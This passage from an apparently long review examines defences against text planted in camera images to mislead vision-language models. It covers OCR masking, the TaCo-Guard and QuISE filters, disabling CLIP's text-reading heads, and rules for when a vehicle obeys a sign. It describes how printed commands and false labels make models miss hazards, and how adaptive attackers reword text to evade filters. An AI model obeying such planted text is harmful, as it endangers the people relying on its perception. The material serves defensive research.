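All four filters lowered the attack's success rate, though each loose version lowered it less than its strict counterpart. Masking all the text worked best. Masking listed keywords was less effective because PPIA's commands don't need any obviously malicious words. Ling and colleagues give the success rates only in a chart, so it is hard to state how large these differences are.

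They also point out that masking all text removes signs that the system needs. A navigation assistant can't find a particular shop if the filter has covered the shop's name. They did not measure this loss, but Lu and colleagues measured a similar one using a comparison method that deletes only the text that the model predicts could affect its answer. With this method, the model kept only about 40% of its normal score on questions that required reading text in ordinary images.

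Covering all text in an image is a sensible defence for a system that never needs to read, such as a camera that sorts fruit, but a poor one for a car or smart glasses. *Dyslexify* (2025), which mainly concerns changes to CLIP itself, also tested a filter that finds text with OCR and blurs it heavily. On photographs of objects with misleading words added, the filter recovered between 79% and 90% of the lost accuracy, depending on the size of the CLIP model. Accuracy on photographs without added words changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The test used digitally added words in ordinary fonts, which are easy for OCR to find, so the filter would probably do less well on handwriting or distant signs.

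### TaCo-Guard, a filter that chooses what to cover

A filter could keep most of the useful text if it covered only suspicious text. The best evidence that this can work on photographs of printed signs comes from the smart-glasses study by Li and colleagues. Their filter, TaCo-Guard, works in three steps:

1. The OCR program EasyOCR finds the text in the photograph.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gives each piece of text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a malicious instruction.
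3. The filter blurs every piece that scores above 0.7 and passes the picture on to the vision-language model.

The table shows attack success rates on the photographs before and after filtering, including the two cases where the filter did least well.

| Model and task | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, misses a hazard | 1.000 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, gives the wrong exit direction | 1.000 | 0.115 |
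| Gemini 2.5 Flash, refuses to analyse the scene | 1.000 | 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, misses a hazard | 0.615 | 0.230 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, describes an event negatively | 0.192 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, describes a person negatively | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Average of twelve models and six tasks | 0.273 | 0.033 |

On average, the filter removed 88% of the successful attacks without any change to the models, which is evidence that preprocessing can stop readable text. The individual rates are less certain. For example, the rate of 0.153 for Qwen3-VL-235B on hazards probably means 4 successes in 26 photographs, which is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 34%.

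The result is also limited because the attack texts were mostly commands, which the scorer is meant to detect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the texts were fairly explicit and that the defence is a prototype. They say it has little effect on normal usefulness because it masks selectively, but they report no measurement of this. A lower attack success rate also doesn't show that the model answered correctly. If the filter blurred the notice and the model then said it couldn't tell whether the stairs were safe, the attack would have failed, but the user would still have no help.

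The study didn't test the filter against an attacker who knew about it. It also used only the easier photographs, taken in bright light from within two metres, so it provides little evidence about dim or distant text.

### A command, a false label and a true warning

Suppose someone wearing smart glasses walks through a market with three pieces of text in view: a notice that orders the glasses' assistant to say the floor is level, the "Grapefruit" card on the crate of oranges, and a genuine "Do not enter" warning on a door with a steep drop behind it. The example below applies TaCo-Guard's rule to invented scores.

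| Text | Score | Decision at 0.7 | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the assistant | 0.95 | Blur | Yes |
| "Grapefruit" on oranges | 0.05 | Keep | No |
| "Do not enter" on the door | 0.75 | Blur | No |

Raising the threshold to 0.8 would leave the warning unblurred, and a good scorer might have given the warning a lower score. But no threshold can separate the false "Grapefruit" card from a true one on the next crate. A filter that receives only the words gives both cards the same score, so it must keep both or blur both. The same applies to SceneTAP's one-word labels.

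In general, if g(t) is the chance that such a filter removes the text t, then

P(removed | t is false here) = P(removed | t is true here) = g(t).

Suppose ten roofs have signs reading "Safe to land" and one sign is false. A filter that always removes these words protects drones from the false sign, but it also removes the nine true ones. Commands to an AI system are easier to filter because few genuine signs address AI systems. The wording alone makes such commands suspicious, which explains how TaCo-Guard can do well without analyzing the scene.

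*DIVA* (2026), a study of attacks that use images to get harmful answers from models, reaches a similar conclusion about keyword filters. OCR found the harmful word in every image in its sample, but the words included "beat", "steal" and "gun", and a filter that rejected them would also reject many harmless images. *DIVA* argues that a useful filter would have to consider the text together with the image and the user's question. Such a filter would need to interpret images itself, so the attack text might mislead it too.

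### Changing the words instead of judging them

QuISE, the defence by Lu and colleagues, avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't need to decide whether a label is true. The vision-language model lists the text in the picture and picks out anything that might affect its answer, and OCR locates that text. The program then makes two copies of the picture, replacing the text with different, unrelated words. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, the program uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original picture.

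In the oranges example, the card might read "Theory" in one copy and "Method" in the other. Neither word suggests a fruit, so the model has to identify the fruit from the contents of the crate. If it answers "oranges" both times, the false label is no longer misleading it.

The researchers tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked images with each of four models. It corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the answers that the attack text had made wrong, and introduced errors in 0.5% to 1.1% of those that were right despite the attack. On the handwritten notes in *SCAM*, it raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy from 78.7% to 95.6%. It caused no new errors in 9,006 answers about ordinary pictures that didn't require reading. These are good results for false labels, which TaCo-Guard's scorer isn't designed to catch.

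QuISE is weak on questions that only the text can answer. It kept only about 80% of Qwen2.5-VL's normal score on reading questions, though that was twice as much as deletion kept. If someone asks for the name of a street, the model will probably give two different answers or none for the edited copies, so the program will keep the original answer, which is right only if the street sign is genuine.

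Yes-or-no questions could cause the opposite problem. Suppose a real notice is the only evidence in the picture that a road is closed. With unrelated words on the notice, the model may well answer twice that the road is open, and the program would then accept that answer and discard the warning. Lu and colleagues don't report this case separately, but it is a plausible source of some of the lost score.

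QuISE also takes longer than a simple mask, because the model has to select the text, approve the replacements and answer up to three times. The delay may be acceptable for a question about a photograph, but it is a more serious problem for a moving vehicle.

### What a low false-alarm rate means on the road

A false alarm here means removing genuine text. Even a rare false alarm adds up, because nearly all the text that a car passes is genuine. Here is an illustrative calculation for eight hours of driving in a town, with invented numbers:

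- The camera picks up 10 new pieces of genuine text a minute, or 4,800 in the day.
- One in twenty matters for driving, which makes 240.
- The filter wrongly removes 1% of genuine text and correctly removes 90% of attack text.
- The car meets one attack sign.

The filter removes 48 pieces of genuine text that day, including two or three that matter for driving. It removes 0.9 attack signs on average, so about 98% of what it removes is genuine. Attack signs are probably much rarer than one a day at present, which would make that share even higher. To remove fewer than one important sign a week, the filter would need a false-alarm rate below 0.06%.

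Some losses would do no harm, because a car may already have the speed limit from its map and will usually photograph a sign several times. If the filter judges each of five pictures independently, it has only a 5% chance of removing a genuine sign from at least one of them. But the repetition also helps the attacker. To keep an attack sign from the model completely, the filter has to remove it from all five pictures, which it does only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice, the filter's mistakes would tend to recur from one picture to the next, making it more likely to remove either kind of sign from all five.

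Which error is worse depends on what the car does next. A car that stops when it is unsure can tolerate losing a "Road open" sign but not a "Road closed" sign. Filters that score only the text's wording don't account for this difference. Li and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for TaCo-Guard on ordinary street text, so this calculation can't include TaCo-Guard.

### When OCR and the model read different text

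An OCR filter can cover only the text that the OCR program finds, so an attack still reaches the model if it uses text that the model can read but OCR misses. The filter may also needlessly cover text that the model couldn't have read.

OCR missed some text even in simple images. *FigStep* (2023), an early study of harmful requests written in pictures, reports that EasyOCR detected the text in 89% of them on average. The researchers then made the text harder to see to show that an attacker could work around OCR.

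On a street, the gap could vary with the view. The first column of numbers below gives GPT-4o's rates in the PPIA tests by Ling and colleagues. The OCR rates are invented and apply to cases where the model would follow the text.

| View | Model follows the text | OCR finds that text | Attack succeeds despite the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the front | 93% | 95% | 5% |
| At 45 degrees | 69% | 50% | 35% |
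| At night | 95% | 80% | 19% |
| Text in Chinese, OCR set up only for English | 88% | 0% | 88% |

Without a filter, turning the sign away from the camera made the attack weaker. With this filter, the slanted sign would be seven times as effective as the one facing the camera, because OCR stops reading the text at a smaller angle than the model does. Testing only from the front could therefore greatly overstate how well the filter works. None of these studies reports OCR's detection rate on the same photographs at each angle and light level, so the real gap between OCR and the model is unknown.

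Language is in principle the easiest gap to close, because a developer can use OCR and a scorer that both handle many languages. Li and colleagues don't report separate filter results for their Chinese and German texts.

QuISE reduces the mismatch by prompting the model itself for the text it can read. It still relies on OCR to locate the words, and if it can't reliably match the model's reading to the OCR output, it leaves the image unchanged and the attack text keeps its full effect.

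A filter that checks the full-size photograph could also approve one text while the model reads another in a smaller copy. In an experiment by İncidelen and colleagues, shrinking the images changed which text the models read. The overlaid letters in that experiment are very unlike ordinary signs, but running the filter on the exact image that the model will receive is a simple precaution.

### Attackers who know the filter

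PPIA's commands got past keyword masking even though nobody designed them to. An adaptive attacker would choose text specifically to evade the filter. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with printed signs and an OCR filter, so the fourth premise relies on evidence from other settings.

The most direct evidence concerns programs that use websites on a person's behalf. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker the rules of each defence and up to ten rounds of feedback to rewrite a misleading pop-up. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both across 10 defences for agents that work from screenshots and across 11 for agents that also use the page's code. The defences included warnings in the agent's instructions and detectors that inspect the screenshot.

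These attackers could use ordinary words in their pop-ups because the harmful part, the address behind the button, didn't appear in the screenshot. Someone with a printed sign lacks that advantage, since a sign has only its words and its place in the scene. But the words on a false label can also be ordinary, because the harm comes from where the label is.

Rewording also works on recent models. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised the text in a digital image based on the model's responses. Their attack made GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro issue a harmful software command in at least 47% of cases when the user had asked for something unrelated. Earlier attacks that simply wrote an instruction into the image reached at most 18% on commercial models. The attack adapted to the models rather than to a filter, but adapting to a filter would use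 the same method of revising the text from feedback.

An attacker who puts up a sign in the street usually can't see how a passing car responds, and ten rounds of feedback would take ten visits, each with a new sign. But an attacker who buys the same glasses or robot can run those rounds at home. Keeping the filter's rules secret would therefore give little protection to a product that anyone can buy, and somewhat more to a system that runs only inside one company's vehicles.

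A filter that stops only commands would still make attacks harder. An attacker who switches from commands to false labels must again guess what people will ask and put the sign next to the right object. On a busy street, where people could ask many different questions, the filter could prevent many attacks. It would protect the landing drone much less, because the drone's question never changes and the label "Safe to land" was already enough to fool it.

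## Defences inside the model and in the decision to act

Besides filtering the picture, researchers have tried leaving the text in view and changing how the model, or the machine it controls, responds to it. Some want the model to ignore text in the scene entirely. Others want it to read a label such as "Grapefruit" but check it against the fruit in the crate. If the text is a command, the machine has to judge whether to obey it. Most test results so far concern ignoring text, and almost none concern judging commands.

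### The attention heads that carry words

CLIP's image encoder keeps one vector for each patch of the picture and one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. The final value of the class token is the summary that CLIP compares with captions. Information moves from the patches to the class token through attention heads. In simplified form, each head adds

Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

to the class token, where vⱼ is what the head extracts from patch j and aⱼ is the weight it gives that patch. If a sticky note fills four patches and a head puts nearly all its weight on those four, the head brings the written word into the summary and little else.

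*Dyslexify* located such heads in five CLIP models. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the written word from the class token after each layer. Accuracy on the object rose gradually, while accuracy on the word was low in the first half of the layers, then rose abruptly and exceeded 99% by the last layer. The researchers then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the picture fell on the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the layers, had very high shares, and accuracy on the word improved only after the layers that contained them. Attacks became less effective when the researchers shifted these heads' attention away from the patches and more effective when they shifted it towards the patches, which is good evidence that the heads help cause the error.

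The defence ranks attention heads by the share of their attention that goes to text, then switches them off one at a time by zeroing their contribution to the class token. It leaves a head off only if this improves accuracy on attacked images, and it stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point. The search switched off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and 24 to 29 in each of the others, never much more than a tenth of a model's heads.

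| CLIP model | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after | Added words, before | Added words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% |

On average, switching the heads off recovered 69% of the accuracy lost to the added words and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.2 points. The study's OCR filter recovered more on the same pictures, but switching heads off adds no computation for each new image and doesn't depend on a program finding the text. It also raised accuracy on photographs with handwritten notes by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model and dataset.

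Switching off a model's text heads makes it much worse at reading. On a test where CLIP must match a picture of a word to the right word in a short list, accuracy fell from about 56% to 25% for ViT-B and from about 75% to 54% for ViT-bigG. The researchers say that the altered models are unsuitable for tasks that benefit from reading. The models do suit tasks like melanoma detection, which require no reading. On one set of skin photographs, added words cut a medical model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off its text heads raised it to 81.4%.

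*Dyslexify* did not test an adaptive attacker, on the grounds that written words, unlike pixel patterns, can't be optimised by following gradients. That isn't a strong reason, because CHAI's search uses only the target's answers and could run just as well against a model with some heads switched off.

### Finding the heads without labelled pictures

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), an earlier defence, leaves the image encoder unchanged and puts a learned token before each class name in the captions. The token is trained so that captions match objects rather than the words written on them, with a second training goal that keeps each class name close to its original meaning. Lu and colleagues point out that both this method and *Dyslexify* are specific to CLIP-style models. A model that writes its own answers has no list of captions in which to put a prefix.

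*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, which appeared at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2026, finds the heads with less data. Attention to text is an imperfect sign that a head carries words, since a head may attend to a patch and extract little from it. The method therefore also considers what the head extracts. It draws many random directions in the head's output. For each direction, Vⱼ is the part of vⱼ that points that way, and F = Σⱼ aⱼVⱼ is the head's total output in that direction. The effect of a little more attention to patch j is

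gⱼ = aⱼ (Vⱼ − F).

Suppose a head attends to three patches showing a word, a wheel and some sky. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and their values of V are 4, 3 and 0, so F is 2.75. Then g is about 0.63 for the word, 0.06 for the wheel and negative for the sky. The method sets negative values to zero and averages g separately over the text patches and the other patches. Here those averages are about 0.63 and 0.03, so the text's share is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. By default, the method flags heads whose average share is more than one standard deviation above the mean for their layer.

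The search uses 1,280 pictures with text added at known positions, needs no labels for the objects in them, and takes under a minute per model. *Dyslexify* took between one and seven hours on its full set of labelled pictures, although it found nearly the same heads with a much smaller set. The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models. The *Dyslexify* results in it come from a rerun on a small sample of data.

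| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Text added by an image editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Training-free | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% |

The Disentangling and PAINT datasets consist of photographs with sticky notes, while RTA-100 mixes real and digital attacks. The training-free method did best on all four attacked datasets, though Disentangling and PAINT have fewer than 200 pictures each. None of the three methods eliminated the problem, since accuracy on attacked images was almost always lower than on ordinary images.

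The same team's *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, from November 2026, switches a head off only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures. This reduced the average accuracy loss on ordinary images from 0.4 to 0.3 points with one way of choosing the heads and from 1.0 to 0.2 with another, but accuracy on attacked pictures fell by 0.5 to 5.6 points. A genuine street sign would presumably also produce a strong output, so this refinement mainly protects pictures without text and doesn't help a model that has to read some signs and ignore others.

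### Why larger models gain much less

Many larger vision-language models use the vectors of all the patches and ignore the class token. Stopping a word from reaching the class token gives them little protection, because the language model still receives the patches that contain the word. *Dyslexify* acknowledges this limit. For larger models, the training-free method instead sets the whole output of a flagged head to zero for every patch.

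The training-free study tested larger models on RIO-Bench, which Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Read or Ignore?* to measure reading and robustness on the same photographs. Each photograph comes with one question about an object and another about genuine text in the scene, and with versions that have a misleading word added. On object questions with misleading words, switching off the flagged heads raised the average accuracy of each of seven models by 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 70.1% to 71.7%. Waseda and colleagues measured 96.1% for this model without attack words, so the method recovered only about 6% of the loss. Only the results on CLIP by itself fit the abstract's description of the gains as substantial. The study also left out RIO-Bench's reading questions, so how much the method impairs reading in these larger models is unknown.

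Li and colleagues, working on smart glasses, tried another change inside the encoder. Their token-drift method runs the original photograph and a copy cleaned by their filter, TaCo-Guard, through the encoder. Where the two vectors for a patch differ unusually strongly, it moves the original vector towards the clean one. In a preliminary test on only the exit-direction task, the attack success rate fell from 34.6% to 7.6% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to zero on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The test used about 26 photographs per model, so successful attacks probably fell from nine to two on Llama and from one to none on Qwen.

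TaCo-Guard alone had produced the same four rates. The token-drift method may preserve more of the picture than blurring does, but this test gives no evidence that it stops more attacks. The method also can't correct anything the filter missed, because the two copies would then contain the same text.

### Learning when to read

Waseda and colleagues show that a model can easily become robust by no longer reading text. They trained six models on 16,000 examples in two ways, one using only object questions with misleading words and the other using an equal mix of object and reading questions. They also tried prompting an unmodified model to reason before answering. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice object questions and open reading questions.

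| Version | Objects, no attack | Objects, attack | Reading, no attack | Reading, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Prompted to reason first | 96.2% | 64.0% | 72.1% | 70.3% |
| Trained on object questions | 97.9% | 98.7% | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| Trained on both | 98.1% | 98.7% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

Training on object questions cut LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on ordinary reading questions from 54.5% to 15.3%, while training on the mixture left it at 53.2%. The two kinds of training would have scored about equally on a test that contained only object questions.

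The near-perfect scores on object questions may partly reflect a shortcut. The attack word was always one of the wrong options, so the trained Qwen model may have partly learned that an option written in the picture is never the answer. That would fit with its scoring higher with the hardest attack words in the picture (99.4%) than with none (98.1%). At a market stall, a model following this rule would reject "oranges" whenever a card correctly labelled them. The shortcut can't explain all of the improvement, because accuracy also rose a great deal on open questions, which have no options to eliminate. Adding correct labels to some of the test pictures would show how much the model relies on it.

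Training only the language model worked nearly as well as training it together with the vision encoder, while training only the encoder worked badly. This makes sense because the encoder in these models processes the picture without the user's question, so its output can't depend on whether the user wants a sign read. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the encoder an instruction, so the same encoder can represent either the text or the rest of the image. An instruction to ignore text made it more robust to a misleading sticker.

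Such an instruction helps when the question makes clear whether text matters, as "What fruit is this?" and "What does the card say?" do. Asking a drone which roof is safe doesn't make this clear, because a genuine sign could be useful evidence. The drone needs some way to weigh the sign against the other evidence.

### Treating text as a claim

One way to do this is to ask how much more often such a sign appears when it is true than when it is false. If the sign and the rest of the picture count as separate pieces of evidence,

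odds of "safe" after reading = odds before reading × P(sign | safe) / P(sign | unsafe).

Suppose a roof looks crowded, and the odds that it is safe are 1 to 20. A drone correctly reads a "Safe to land" sign on it. If owners put this sign on 10% of safe roofs and attackers put it on 1% of unsafe roofs, the sign multiplies the odds by 10, which gives 1 to 2, so the drone should still land elsewhere. If attackers put it on 10% of unsafe roofs, the sign is not evidence of safety, and the odds stay at 1 to 20.

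What can serve as a check depends on the claim:

| Claim in the text | Possible check | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe to land" | People or obstacles in the image or a laser scan | The danger is invisible, such as a weak roof |
| "Grapefruit" on a crate | Shape and colour of the fruit | The box is closed |
| A street name | Map and position | The map is old or the position is wrong |
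| "Road closed" | Recent traffic reports | The closure is only minutes old |

The best measured results for checking text against other evidence come from QuISE, the word-replacing method by Lu and colleagues, which compares text with the rest of the same image. Checks against a map, a laser scanner or an earlier camera frame remain proposals, since no published test seems to measure how often they would expose a false sign. In their survey of robot security, Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend recording where each stored fact about a scene came from and checking the fact against other sensors and earlier moments. They describe several systems that do part of this but give no success rates against misleading text.

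Viewing an object from another angle could be a simple way to catch false labels. A mug still looks like a mug from the side, but a sticker on it becomes hard to read, and PPIA's printed commands rarely worked at 60 degrees. A robot that accepted an object's name only if it identified the object the same way from the front and the side might therefore reject many false labels. But the same rule would reject a genuine street sign, which is just as hard to read from the side.

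Earlier frames help only if the attack hasn't already affected what the robot remembers of them. In Iranmanesh and Liu's simulation, a household robot stored a sticker's false label in its map without recording the label's source. Comparing a new image with that map would therefore mean checking the sticker against a label it had produced. If the map recorded that a label came from written words, the robot could look again for physical features, such as a handle or a rim, before reaching for the object.

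A second model is also a weaker check when it shares the planner's weaknesses. If a sign misleads the planner 88% of the time and an independent checker 20% of the time, it misleads both about 18% of the time. If the checker is the same model given the same picture, the rate may stay close to 88%. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn about such shared weaknesses.

### Deciding whether to obey

A machine cannot use a map or scanner to refute an instruction such as "Proceed". One possible defence is authentication, in which the machine obeys only people or devices whose identity it can verify. Burbano and colleagues argue that this works only in closed settings, such as a home where a smart speaker takes orders from household members. On a public street or in a disaster zone, strangers may have something important to say. They also reject switching off the machine's ability to read, because self-driving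 cars already have trouble understanding road workers who direct traffic with signs. They conclude that the machine has to decide whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical state, surroundings and mission.

A road worker's handwritten "Slow" board is a good test of this argument. The board has no digital signature, is not on any map and doesn't look like a standard sign, so a car that required authentication would ignore it and might hit someone. Under Burbano and colleagues' standard, the car should slow down because there are cones ahead, slowing is safe in its present state, and it will still reach its destination.

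A stranger's "Proceed" sign fails the same standard when there are people on the crossing. If the crossing is empty and the car has right of way, the car can go without the sign. In both cases the car can decide well without knowing who is holding the sign.

The costs of the two possible mistakes explain why the boards deserve different treatment. Let H be the harm from obeying a false sign and B the harm from ignoring a genuine one. Obeying is better when the probability that the sign is genuine exceeds

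H / (H + B).

| Instruction | H, harm from obeying a false sign | B, harm from ignoring a genuine sign | Obey above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow" near roadworks | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| "Proceed" into a lane with possible oncoming traffic | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

The numbers are invented, but the "Proceed" row describes a common situation. At roadworks with one open lane, a worker may wave cars past a red light and onto the wrong side of the road. A genuine sign then gives the same instruction as an attacker's sign would, and the danger may be round a bend where no sensor can detect it. The car can't decide from appropriateness alone, so it needs evidence of authority, such as a message from the road operator, or a human who can decide for it. Authentication is therefore still useful for the few instructions that are dangerous to obey wrongly, even though it can't be required for all of them.

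Attackers can also abuse the low threshold for "Slow". Liu, Guo and colleagues describe attacks that use safety warnings to make a robot stop repeatedly. If cars stopped for every handwritten board, anyone could block a street by writing one, and the small harm to each car could add up to a large harm across a city.

Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest attaching privileges to sources, so that each sentence reaches the planner with a record of its source and the actions it may influence. Text in the scene might be allowed to reduce a car's speed but never to cancel a stop. This would apply the reasoning above without identifying anyone. A separate program can enforce fixed rules, such as "never enter a crossing with a person on it", on whatever plan the model produces. The survey lists several such rule checkers. However, nobody can write down every rule in advance, and a rule about people on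 the crossing is useless if a false label has already made the system record the crossing as empty.

There are no published results for any of these proposals against printed signs. A developer shouldn't leave the judgement entirely to the model that reads the sign, since GPT-4o's output directed the small robot car to proceed even after mentioning the risk of a collision.

### What training and proofs can guarantee

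Burbano and colleagues also suggest training models against injected instructions. A developer would show the model pictures containing commands and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This can lower the attack success rate for text of any size, but a new sign might still work. Even Opus 5's perfect record in browser tests doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail. Waseda and colleagues trained their model against misleading words, not commands.

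A provable defence can guarantee that text up to a certain size won't change the model's answer. Such defences exist for adversarial patches, and Burbano and colleagues think the idea could extend to readable signs. One version classifies many narrow strips of the picture separately and lets them vote. In a picture 224 pixels wide, strips 20 pixels wide that start at every pixel and wrap round at the edge give 224 votes. A sign m pixels wide touches at most m + 19 strips. Each vote that switches from the leading answer to a rival cuts the lead by two, so the answer is certain to stand if its lead is greater than 2(m + 19).

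| Width of the sign | Strips it can touch | Lead needed, out of 224 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 pixels (10% of the picture) | 41 | More than 82 |
| 81 pixels (36%) | 100 | More than 200 |
| 93 pixels (42%) or more | 112 or more | Impossible |

In PPIA's simulations, the attack worked best when the object carrying the text filled 13% of the picture. A square object of that size is 36% as wide as a square picture, so almost all the strips would have to give the same answer for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee therefore weakens as a car approaches a sign and the text becomes easier to read. It also covers only one sign at a time and a fixed list of answers, and it doesn't show that the certified answer is correct.

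The proof also applies to genuine signs. If no sign up to 22 pixels wide can change the answer from "go" to "stop", a real stop sign of that size can't change it either.
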